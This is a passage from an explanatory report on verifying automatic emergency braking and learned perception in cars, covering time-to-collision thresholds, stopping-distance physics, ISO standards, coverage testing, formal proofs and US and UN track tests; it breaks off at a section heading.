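# Verifying automatic emergency braking and learned perception, and what software updates can break in each

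## Emergency braking, learned perception and the meaning of verification

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, adopted a rule that requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. Most manufacturers must comply by September 2029. According to the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), police reported nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and 1,798 people died in them. About 90 per cent of new light vehicles manufactured in 2022 already had some version of AEB.

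Learned perception is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns raw sensor data into objects with positions and speeds. Emergency braking systems increasingly use it to detect what is in front of the car, but the decision to brake usually comes from a short rule written by an engineer. Carmakers can change either part with a software update, and evidence that the old version was safe does not automatically apply to the new one.

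### One braking event, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking comes up behind a slower one on a city street. The braking system starts with data from the car's sensors. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure the distance to the reflecting object and how fast that distance is changing. A camera records only a grid of brightness and colour values. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points.

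Perception software has to find vehicles and pedestrians in this data. A tracker then matches each object with the one found a moment earlier, so that the system can estimate how it moves. The result is a short list with entries such as "vehicle, same lane, 20 metres ahead, gap shrinking by 8 metres per second", where the last number is the closing speed. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes production braking algorithms as working on this kind of tracked object list. The braking threshold is the fixed rule that turns distance, closing speed and similar numbers into a decision, so it can work without the image itself.

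A complete rule appears in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026). It divides the range *r* by the closing speed |*v*|, which gives the time to collision (TTC), and then takes off one second:

TTC = *r* / |*v*|  and  TTC_eff = TTC − 1.0 s

The car brakes if the range is between 3 and 25 metres, TTC_eff is below 2.5 seconds, and a score computed from the camera image at the radar target reaches a fixed level. For the car 20 metres ahead with a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds and TTC_eff is 1.5 seconds, so the software sends a command to the brake actuator if the camera score is high enough. With a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the two times are 4 and 3 seconds, and the software does not brake. Other thresholds compare the gap with the car's stopping distance and are equally explicit.

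Engineers write explicit rules for the braking threshold and for building up brake pressure afterwards, but they usually train the perception step. In *Safe AI*, a white paper that uses emergency braking as its running example, Rueß and Burton (2022) observe that sensing now often relies on neural networks, while the planning of behaviour mostly remains conventional software. Whether a network estimates distance and closing speed can depend on the sensor. A radar measures both directly, whereas a camera-only system has to infer them from the picture and may well use a network to do so.

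Automatic emergency braking does not always need a trained network. Pan and colleagues built a lidar system without one. It discards points outside the car's predicted path, groups the remaining points by closeness, matches the groups from one scan to the next with a standard assignment algorithm, and issues a yes-or-no brake request. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses a test case in which a neural network is used to detect the obstacle and a programmed controller then selects no braking, light braking or full braking. Updates are awkward in this second system because a trained component feeds a programmed one.

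### Two ways to fail, and two kinds of check

A false activation, which drivers know as phantom braking, is braking when no collision is imminent. In its standard ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard lists this example under "triggering conditions", the circumstances that bring out a weakness. A missed activation is a failure to brake when a collision is imminent. In *Conservative Perception Models*, the controller does nothing unless the network has detected the obstacle, so the car does not brake for an obstacle that the network never detects, however well the controller works.

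Reducing one of these failures increases the other. Raising the time limit makes the car brake earlier and miss fewer hazards, but it also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often.

The performance envelope is the range of speeds, distances and conditions within which a function is known to work. The envelope of the radar rule above ends at 25 metres, so the rule gives no command for a stopped car 30 metres ahead, even at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, when the car is only a second and a half away. Regulators also set performance envelopes. In the 2023 proposal that preceded its final rule, NHTSA wanted cars to avoid a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also braked. The same proposal required automatic braking at any forward speed above 10 km/h, including speeds higher than those tested. The tests would therefore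 have given direct evidence for only part of the envelope in which the braking had to work.

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. For the radar rule, an engineer enters a range of 20 metres, a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a passing camera score, and confirms that the rule issues a brake command. Validation means showing that the specified system is safe enough in real use. For this, the engineer checks whether 2.5 seconds was a sensible limit and whether the whole car, sensors included, behaves acceptably in traffic. A rule can pass every verification test and still fail validation because its specification was poor.

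Validation requires a numerical threshold for "safe enough". In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through an example from ISO 21448 in which emergency braking must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this threshold, the test fleet must drive about three times that distance without a false activation. The benchmark is strict because many false activations end without a crash, but Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is also lenient because it overlooks the collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent.

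A regression is something that worked in the old software version and fails in the new one. Suppose a developer lowers the limit in the radar rule from 2.5 to 2.0 seconds to reduce phantom braking. At 20 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, TTC_eff is about 2.3 seconds, so the old version brakes and the new one does not. If the driver needed that braking, the update has introduced a regression, which in this case anyone can find with simple arithmetic.

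### Deterministic does not mean easy to verify

Determinism and predictability are different properties, but people often confuse them when they contrast a deterministic threshold with an unpredictable neural network. A function is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and internal state. After training, a carmaker normally freezes the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training has adjusted. The network is then a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, so the same camera frame yields the same objects. There are exceptions, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the last digits through rounding, and some designs draw random samples while they run. Engineers can usually remove both effects, with some loss of speed or function.

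Rueß and Burton attribute the loss of testability in AI systems to nondeterminism. That explanation may fit a system that keeps learning on the road, but it does not fit a frozen perception network. Nondeterminism can also affect conventional software. One of their own footnotes describes a NASA study of conventional software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. The study found potential race conditions, in which the result depends on which of several parallel processes gets to a sensor reading first, and concluded that the software was "untestable".

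The words "internal state" in the definition also matter for written rules. Pan and colleagues' system generally brakes only when a hazard persists over consecutive scans, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. The same scan can therefore trigger braking or not, depending on the scans before it. The rule is still deterministic, but testers have to set its internal state as well as its inputs.

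A threshold is easier to verify partly because it has few inputs. The radar rule takes a range, a closing speed and one camera score. A one-megapixel colour image contains three million values, and nobody can work through a meaningful fraction of their combinations.

The threshold also has a written specification, so an engineer can say in advance what the right answer is for any inputs. "Pedestrian" has no such specification. Rueß and Burton describe learned components as specified by data, meaning example inputs with the desired outputs, which leaves open what should happen between the examples. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues identify the same gap in mathematical proof in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the record of a 2024 seminar of industry and university researchers. A safety requirement refers to things such as a person on the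 road, while a network works on pixels, and how to map one onto the other remains an open problem. The participants had seen formal verification succeed on decision-making and path-planning components, but they thought it a poor fit for problems with as many dimensions as a neural network has.

One line of algebra shows that if the radar rule brakes at 20 metres for a closing speed of 8 metres per second, it also brakes at that distance for every higher speed, given the same camera score. Dividing the distance by a higher speed gives a shorter time. A neural network also has a formula, but it has millions of terms, and nobody can draw such a conclusion by reading it. A network that detects a pedestrian in one frame may lose the same pedestrian in the next. As Rueß and Burton note, relatively small disturbances of the input can often alter the output. Determinism helps only by letting an engineer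 replay the failure.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

Car standards separate two kinds of hazard. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Its vocabulary volume limits the scope to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems (ISO, 2018), such as a radar that fails or a programming error that stops the threshold software from applying its limit. The first edition, since withdrawn, stated that the standard does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2011). ISO 21448 covers the second kind of hazard, in which a component works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The road sign that sets off the brakes is an example. No part has failed and the code contains no error, but perception was not accurate enough for that stretch of highway. The goal of ISO 21448 is called "safety of the intended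 functionality" (SOTIF), and the standard's introduction identifies functions that use machine learning as especially exposed to such hazards.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can each apply to both a coded threshold and a perception network. ISO 21448 covers incomplete or ill-chosen specifications, so it applies to a threshold that engineers coded perfectly but with a range limit too short for the speeds at which people drive. ISO 26262 applies to a perception network that runs on faulty memory. A braking system with learned perception therefore needs both standards, although ISO 26262 offers little for the network's own weaknesses. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska et al. (2026) compared standards by the limitations they cover, including poor generalisation to new situations and poor robustness to disturbed inputs. They marked none of these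 limitations as covered by ISO 26262 and several as covered by ISO 21448. They also list ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document specifically on machine-learning components in vehicles. ISO has had ISO 21448 marked for revision since October 2025.

### What to check again after a change

Anyone who updates such a car needs to know what to check again when either part changes. Separate evidence for each part is useful only while the two remain compatible.

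Changing the written rule can invalidate earlier evidence about perception. Rueß and Burton propose working backwards from the safety of the whole car to the set of perception outputs from which the controller can keep the car safe. Perception then has to deliver an output inside that set. If engineers later replace the controller, the old evidence about perception still holds provided that the new controller can cope with every output the old one could. (The white paper prints this condition the other way round, but the argument fails if the new controller copes with fewer outputs.) A rule that brakes later may not meet the condition, because an overestimate of the distance that was harmless before can now leave the car too little room to stop.

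A change to perception can cause errors even when the braking rule is unchanged. For example, a network might supply the closing speed to the radar rule. Suppose the true closing speed is 5 metres per second at 20 metres, where the rule should not brake. If the network reports 6 after an update, TTC_eff drops from 3 seconds to about 2.3, and the car brakes. The rule has still met its specification, and every verification result for it remains valid.

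Betschinske and colleagues discuss splitting this risk into two factors, which are how often the system wrongly predicts a collision and how likely the decision logic is to brake when that happens. A new perception network can change both. It can change the second if, for instance, its false objects last longer and so pass a rule that waits for several scans. Where the second factor may depend on the system in this way, they know of no established method for adjusting a value measured on an earlier version. Engineers may then have to measure the behaviour of the decision threshold again, even though the threshold itself hasn't changed.

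## How a braking threshold works and why it can be checked completely

School physics is enough to work out when a car has to start braking. This depends on how fast the gap is closing, how long the brakes take to respond and how hard they then slow the car. Because the calculation involves so few numbers, an engineer can check a braking threshold over its whole range and prove things about it that no amount of test driving could establish.

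### The distance needed to stop

Take a car that approaches a stationary object at closing speed *c*. For the first *t* seconds, while the software decides and the brakes respond, the car keeps its speed and covers *c* × *t* metres. It then slows at a constant deceleration *a* and stops after *c*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *c*/2, so it covers another *c*²/(2*a*) metres. The distance it needs is

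*d* = *ct* + *c*²/(2*a*)

Dividing by the closing speed gives the matching time to collision, which is the latest moment at which the system can command full braking and still avoid contact:

TTC = *t* + *c*/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the numbers are as follows.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Distance during delay (m) | Distance while braking (m) | Total (m) | Time to collision (s) |
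|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 6.25 | 10.25 | 1.025 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 8 | 12 | 56.25 | 68.25 | 2.275 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 50 | 58 | 2.9 |

The braking part grows with the square of the speed, so tripling the speed from 10 to 30 metres per second multiplies it by nine. Both formulas also hold for an object moving ahead at a steady speed, because the car only has to reduce the closing speed to zero.

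The last row represents a very slippery wet road. A car's deceleration cannot exceed the road's friction coefficient times gravity, 9.8 m/s². *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt and 0.2 to 0.5 for slush. A deceleration of 4 m/s² needs a coefficient of only about 0.4. On an ordinary wet road with a coefficient of 0.7, the car in the last row could stop in about 37 metres. The pessimistic figure is still useful for planning because the friction is rarely known before the car brakes.

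The delay *t* should also account for the time brake pressure takes to build up. Khayyat, Arrigoni and Cheli (2021), in *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System*, quote a formula for brakes whose deceleration rises at a steady rate. It implies that the build-up adds almost as much stopping distance as a pure delay half as long. A *t* of 0.4 seconds could therefore represent 0.2 seconds of sensing and computing plus a 0.4-second build-up.

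### From a time limit to a performance envelope

The simplest braking threshold is a single time limit *T*. The car brakes when the time to collision falls below *T*, and it avoids contact only if *T* is at least *t* + *c*/(2*a*). Rearranging this gives the highest closing speed that the rule can handle:

*c*_max = 2*a*(*T* − *t*)

With *T* = 1.6 seconds, the limit is 19.2 metres per second (69 km/h) on the dry road and 9.6 metres per second (35 km/h) at a deceleration of 4 m/s². An update that changes *T* changes both limits.

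Just beyond the limit, the car hits the object at low speed. At 20 metres per second on the dry road, it starts braking 32 metres away, one metre too late, and hits the object at 4 metres per second. In general, the impact speed is the square root of *c*(*c* − *c*_max). A car that approaches at 30 metres per second on the dry road therefore hits the object at 18, and one that approaches at 20 on the slippery road hits it at 14.4.

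The UN requirements for passenger cars follow the same curve. The Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces them from UN Regulation 152. On a dry road and in good visibility, a car must avoid a stationary or steadily moving car at closing speeds of up to 40 km/h. Above that, a fully loaded car may hit the target at up to 10 km/h when closing at 42 km/h, 15 at 45, 25 at 50, 30 at 55 and 35 at 60. Putting *c*_max = 40 km/h into the impact formula gives 9.2, 15, 22.4, 28.7 and 34.6, which match the regulation's figures when rounded up to a multiple of five. A fixed time limit would therefore deliver the required performance, whether or not the drafters reasoned that way.

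A limit on range can shrink the envelope further. The radar rule's time limit is 3.5 seconds with its one-second deduction added back, which would be enough to stop from almost 50 metres per second on the dry road. But a car can stop within the rule's 25-metre range only from speeds up to about 17 metres per second.

### Why carmakers keep the limit low

A time limit of 2.9 seconds would let the car stop in time from 20 metres per second even on the slippery road. It would start braking 58 metres from the object instead of 32, which is 1.3 seconds earlier. Many ordinary situations resolve in those 1.3 seconds because the car ahead turns off or the driver changes lane, and a system with the higher limit would brake unnecessarily in all of them.

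A system that brakes at the last moment when braking can prevent a collision may still intervene while the driver has time to steer. Khayyat and colleagues describe designs that compute a "last point to steer", the latest time to collision at which the driver can still swerve around the object. For a sideways move of *s* metres at a sideways acceleration of *a*, this time is the square root of 2*s*/*a*, whatever the speed. With *s* = 1.8 metres and *a* = 8 m/s², it is about 0.67 seconds. The last point to brake at 20 metres per second, leaving out the delay, is 1.25 seconds. A driver who plans to pull out one second before reaching a parked van is still safe, but a system that brakes at 1.25 seconds has already intervened. One design in their review therefore brakes lightly at high speed while steering is still possible and fully once it is not. This reduces false activations, but in some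 cases the car will have a slower collision that earlier braking would have prevented.

Sensor errors are another reason to set a low threshold. If perception reports an object that does not exist, a low threshold leaves more time for the error to disappear before the car brakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) write in *Vision Zero*, a proposal from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, that emergency braking usually starts one to two seconds before impact. They explain that sudden hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, so manufacturers tune their systems for extremely few false activations and accept more missed ones.

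Regulators restrict early braking too. In the heavy-vehicle tests in UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), emergency braking must not start until the time to collision is down to 3.0 seconds. A lorry approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h, with a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.4 seconds, would need to start braking about 3.2 seconds before the collision to stop in time. With this limit, it could slow down a great deal but could not avoid the collision by emergency braking alone.

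### Warning first, then braking in stages

Manufacturers reduce the trade-off by starting with measures that do little harm if unnecessary. The UN regulation for cars requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if the system can predict the collision that early. With *T* = 1.6 seconds, the warning would come at 2.4 seconds. During emergency braking, the system must demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². For heavy vehicles, the 2014 regulation allows some braking during the warning, but this may reduce speed by no more than 15 km/h or 30 per cent of the total speed reduction, whichever is higher.

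Khayyat and colleagues describe a Mazda algorithm that tries to avoid every collision, even in extreme cases. It warned so often that drivers became desensitised to the warnings.

Braking can also come in steps. One design in the same review sets braking at 3 m/s² once the time to collision falls to 2.0 seconds, 6 m/s² at 1.6 seconds and 10 m/s² at 0.7 seconds. If a car approaches a stationary object at 20 m/s and its brakes respond instantly, the first stage slows it only to about 18.3 m/s, and the second slows it to about 5.5 m/s before full braking begins. If the object is a false detection that vanishes within the first half second, the driver feels only light braking.

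Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, analyse a controller that combines two measures. The first is the time to collision. The second is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, divided by the distance the car travels in two seconds, which they take as a driver's reaction time. The car brakes lightly if one measure falls to its limit and fully if both do.

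A time limit can also vary with the road's friction. Khayyat and colleagues report a version that sets the limit at *c*/(2μ*g*), where μ is the friction coefficient and *g* is gravity. This is the formula derived above without the delay. The limit is longer on slippery roads, so the car brakes earlier, provided it has a good estimate of friction. The sensor-equipped tyre in Khayyat and colleagues' own system can measure friction only after braking has begun.

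### Checking the worst corner

Suppose an engineer has to check every closing speed up to 20 metres per second, every delay from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and every deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s². There are infinitely many combinations, but the engineer only needs to check one, because the required time to collision, *t* + *c*/(2*a*), rises with speed and delay and falls with deceleration. The highest speed, longest delay and weakest braking together require the most time, which is 0.4 + 20/8 = 2.9 seconds. If *T* is at least 2.9 seconds, the rule is sufficient everywhere in the range. If *T* is lower, the car hits the object in this worst case.

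The required distance behaves the same way, so no combination requires more than 58 metres. A sensor that is reliable to 58 metres is good enough for all of them.

The argument works only for a quantity that either always rises or always falls as speed increases. The spare time, *T* minus the required time, falls steadily, but the spare distance rises and then falls. With *T* = 1.6 seconds on the dry road, the spare distance is 2.15 metres at a closing speed of 2 metres per second, 5.75 metres at 10 and 3.9 metres at 15. An engineer who checked only the highest speed would overestimate the smallest spare distance in that range.

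A system is monotone if it preserves order. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) defines this to mean that if one state is at least as large as another in every component, and its inputs are too, then its next state is also at least as large. A car that is already braking fits this definition if the state consists of its closeness to the object and its speed, and the input is the weakness of its brakes. Of two such cars, the one that is nearer, faster and more weakly braked remains nearer and faster. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses the same property to certify a much larger system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries its method needs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

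A car that starts nearer or faster can be safer, because it may brake harder than one further away. Cleaveland and colleagues give an example in which a car decides once per second how hard to brake, choosing 10 m/s² within 11 metres and 3 m/s² beyond that. A car that starts 20 metres away at 9 metres per second is 11 metres away after one second and can brake strongly. At 8 metres per second, it would still be 12 metres away and could only brake weakly. In this model the faster car has the better chance of avoiding a collision.

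Their other counterexample concerns perception. Suppose the chance of detecting the obstacle is 35 per cent at 13 metres and 30 per cent at 14 metres. A car travelling at 11 metres per second that scans once per second has only one useful chance to detect it, so starting a metre closer is safer. Both examples are deliberately coarse, and Cleaveland and colleagues found that the intuition "further and slower is safer" held in most states of their simulated system. Still, the corner argument is a proof only for the stopping calculation after the controller has commanded full braking. A staged controller needs a separate check on each side of every switching point. The radar rule needs these checks at 25 metres, where moving the object further away turns the braking command off.

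### Testing the code and its timing

The calculation shows that the rule is right on paper, but the software in the car also has to follow it. If the radar reports distance in steps of 10 centimetres up to 100 metres, and closing speed in steps of 0.1 metres per second up to 50 metres per second, a rule that uses only these two values has 500,000 possible inputs. A computer can run all of them within seconds and compare each result with the specification. If the software also remembers earlier inputs, there are more cases to check, but often not many. For example, the car in Cleaveland and colleagues' model acts on a detection only if its network has found the obstacle in at least two of the last three frames. There are eight possible histories of three frames, and four of them count as a detection.

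When a rule has too many inputs to test them all, testers concentrate on the places where the answer changes, which is called boundary-value testing. For a limit of 1.6 seconds at 20 metres per second, the boundary is at 32 metres, so the tester tries 31.9, 32.0 and 32.1. Programmers often write "less than" where the specification has "less than or equal to", and only the middle case reveals the error. A closing speed of zero is another boundary, because calculating the time to collision then means dividing by zero. A negative closing speed is also worth testing. The radar rule's formula ignores the sign of the speed, so a car pulling away at 8 metres per second has the same calculated time to collision as one approaching at 8 from the same distance. A test would show whether some other part of the code rules this case out.

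Coverage criteria measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and branch coverage requires them to take both outcomes of every decision. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires them to show that each condition can change the result by itself. The radar rule has four conditions, and five tests are enough:

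- At 20 metres, a closing speed of 8 metres per second and a passing camera score, the car brakes.
- At 2 metres, with the rest unchanged, it does not, because the object is too close for the rule.
- At 26 metres, with the rest unchanged, it does not, because the object is out of range.
- At 20 metres and 5 metres per second, it does not, because there is still enough time.
- At 20 metres and 8 metres per second with a failing camera score, it does not.

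ISO 26262 recommends MC/DC most strongly for software at its highest safety level. But full coverage does not prove that the code is complete. If a programmer forgot the 25-metre limit, the tests could still cover every existing line. Testers therefore derive their cases from the written specification and use coverage to find what they missed.

Timing needs its own analysis because the delay *t* is part of the safety calculation. At 20 metres per second, the car travels two metres further for every extra tenth of a second of delay. An object may appear just after a scan, so at 20 scans per second, 0.05 seconds can pass before the next one. If the system needs a second detection before it acts, that adds another 0.05 seconds. Suppose computing and sending the command takes up to 0.05 seconds and brake build-up adds the equivalent of 0.25 seconds. The total is then 0.4 seconds, which leaves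 no margin.

The corner argument needs the longest delay, not the average. To find the longest delay, engineers analyse the longest path through the compiled program on the actual processor, then add how long more urgent tasks can interrupt it. This is fairly easy for a handful of comparisons, but harder when the same processor also runs large perception programs that compete for memory.

### When the car ahead brakes

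So far the object has stood still or kept a steady speed, but time to collision becomes misleading when the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 10 metres per second behind another at 9.99. With a two-second threshold, the system would not act until the gap had shrunk to two centimetres.

A more ordinary case also ends in a collision. Two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². At first the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. After about 1.15 seconds, the time to collision has fallen to 1.6 seconds. By then the front car has slowed to 10.8 metres per second and needs another 7.3 metres to stop. The gap is 14.7 metres, so the following car has 22 metres to stop but needs 33. Even with equally good brakes, it hits the front car at a closing speed of about 12.4 metres per second.

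Some systems include the front car's deceleration when they predict the time to collision. In this example, such a system brakes half a second earlier and greatly reduces the impact speed, to about 3.4 metres per second, but still does not avoid the crash.

The remedy is to ask beforehand how much room the car would need if the one ahead braked as hard as it could. Let the following car travel at speed *v*, respond after *t* seconds and brake at *a*, and let the front car travel at *u* and brake at *b*. The front car moves on by *u*²/(2*b*) before it stops, so the following car needs a gap of at least

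*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *u*²/(2*b*)

The formula holds if the front car brakes at least as hard as the following one. If the front car brakes more gently, the cars can collide before either has stopped, even though their calculated stopping positions are far enough apart. With both cars travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s², the required gap is 8 metres. If the following car can count on only 5 m/s² while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap is 23 metres. Closing speed alone is no longer enough, because the formula requires both cars' speeds and an assumption about how hard the front car can brake.

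Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their proposal on a safe distance of this kind. Their system would start braking gently as soon as the gap became too small, then gradually brake harder. They argue that a gentle false activation does little harm, so designers could tune the system to miss fewer real hazards. They estimate that it would eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes, assuming that sensing and other failures affect fewer than one dangerous situation in a hundred. The system would intervene far more often than emergency braking does, since many drivers follow more closely than 23 metres at 72 km/h.

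### A proof for a drive of any length

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used such a safe distance in a computer-checked proof that two cars never collide, however long they drive. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The problem was a highway case study set for the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods.

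The model has two cars on one straight lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits and change it at any moment. The controlled car decides at irregular intervals that never exceed a fixed maximum. Its brakes deliver at least a stated minimum deceleration, while the other car may brake at the maximum deceleration. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed.

When the controlled car is behind, its controller may choose any acceleration that still leaves room to stop if the other car brakes as hard as possible. This check includes the distance travelled before the controller's next decision. If the chosen acceleration fails the check, the controller must brake. For a car travelling at constant speed, the check uses the gap formula above plus one car length.

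Prebet and colleagues prove by induction that, if both cars braked at any moment, the controlled car would stop at least a car length behind the other. This condition has to hold at the start, since no controller can prevent a crash that is already unavoidable. The proof then shows that every permitted decision and every stretch of motion preserves it. Speeds, reaction time and braking strengths appear as symbols, so one proof covers every set of values that satisfies the assumptions. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds for the main theorem about following and about 21 seconds for a supporting result about the motion. Prebet and colleagues also proved the opposite case, in which the controlled car is in front and must accelerate to avoid being hit from behind.

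They then compared the proof with the case study's simulator, and the two did not match. In the written specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied controllers, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, and a second controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, so the car sped up. The proof covered the specification but not the simulator's default settings.

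Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and trained a new neural network to choose between braking, coasting and accelerating. The network received positions and speeds as numbers, so it did no perception. They checked its choices against the conditions from the proof and found 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. When they started simulations from those regions, 538 crashes occurred in the default traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in the default traffic. The researchers chose starting points where the network was wrong, so these counts are not crash rates.

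They traced part of the problem to two more mismatches in training. The controlled car always had full braking power, although the specification guaranteed only the minimum, and the cars ahead rarely braked hard. In 1,000 runs with a hard-braking front car and minimum braking power, the car controlled by the network crashed 996 times, even though every run began in a state from which, according to the proof, it could avoid a crash. When a monitor based on the proof replaced the network's unsafe choices with braking, there were no crashes. Others have since tried a simple braking rule alongside a learned driver in the simulator AlpaSim.

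A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, so an ordinary test campaign would have passed it. Verification still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

In 221 of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked as the proof requires. These apparent counterexamples to the theorem occurred because the simulator calculated motion in time steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. Prebet and colleagues had consistently treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, which they acknowledge is not always justified. A proof cannot establish which of the two is closer to a real car, so that requires validation.

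### The measurements must be right within a stated error

In the highway model, the controller receives the other car's exact position and speed, which no sensor can provide. If the measurement error has a known limit, an engineer can account for it with the corner argument. Suppose the system measures a closing speed of 20 metres per second, with errors of up to 1 metre per second in speed and 1 metre in distance. The worst case is a true closing speed of 21 metres per second with the object 1 metre nearer than measured. To allow for this on the dry road, the car has to start braking at a measured distance of 37 metres instead of 33.

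*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states this condition formally for learned perception. A "perception contract" limits how far the perceived state may differ from the true one. The method also ranks states by risk, so that any action that is safe in one state is also safe in less risky states. The car can then act as if it were in the riskiest state that its measurements allow. The theorem guarantees safety only if the perceived state stays within the contract's limit.

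Cleaveland and colleagues simulated a car that used fixed formulas for braking and a neural network, YOLOv3, to detect an obstacle. In 300 approaches from 160 metres at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 20 times, which puts the true crash rate between 4 and 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the network never reports the obstacle, an engineer has no measured distance to add a safety margin to.

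## How complete emergency-braking systems are tested, and what the tests miss

In a track test, testers drive a complete car toward a dummy vehicle or pedestrian and see whether it stops. It can stop only if its sensors, perception software, braking threshold and brakes all work, so the test also checks whether the car detects the obstacle, which a calculation about the threshold does not. But the result is evidence only for conditions like those on the track.

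### The American tests

NHTSA created Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in a May 2024 rule and amended it that November. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains an equipment requirement and a performance requirement. Under the equipment requirement, a car must have a system that brakes for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed above 10 and below 145 km/h, and with a pedestrian at any speed above 10 and below 73 km/h. The performance requirement is stricter but covers only the narrower speed ranges below. Testers choose a speed within those ranges, and the car must warn the driver, brake and avoid touching the dummy.

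| Scenario | Speed of tested car (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead at the same speed brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80, with and without driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
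| Child stepping out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane at 5 km/h | 10–65 | Day and dark |

A robot brakes in place of the driver, pressing the pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²) without help from the system. From 100 km/h, the car would travel 28 metres before the robot brakes and another 98 metres while stopping, so the warning would have to come 4.5 seconds before impact for the robot's braking to be enough. If the warning comes later, the system has to add braking of its own.

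With the 0.4-second delay and 8 m/s² deceleration used earlier, a car travelling at 80 km/h must trigger its brakes about 40 metres from a stopped car to avoid hitting it. The test with a braking car ahead is harder. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the front car immediately brakes at 0.5 g, the following car must be braking fully within about 1.4 seconds to avoid a collision. A system that triggers when the time to collision falls to 1.6 seconds would do so after 1.1 seconds and brake fully after 1.5, so the car would hit the one ahead at a closing speed of about 15 km/h. The real test is a little easier, because the front car may take up to 1.5 seconds to reach its full deceleration.

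The test with a child behind parked cars leaves even less time. The parked cars may stand as close as 2.2 metres to the tested car's centreline, which the child covers in about 1.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time and needs 12 metres to brake. That leaves 10 metres, or about 0.7 seconds, to detect the child, decide to brake and build up brake pressure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of carmakers and suppliers, simulated one version of this scenario and found that the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. NHTSA (2024) later corrected the layout, which had made the test harder than intended for very narrow cars.

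No track test covers 145 km/h, the top of the equipment requirement's speed range. A car would need about 118 metres to stop from that speed, three times as far as from 80 km/h with the same brakes and delay. NHTSA does not use performance tests to check the equipment requirement, and it declined to define "imminent". Manufacturers decide when the system brakes, as long as their choice is not clearly wrong.

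### No contact on any run

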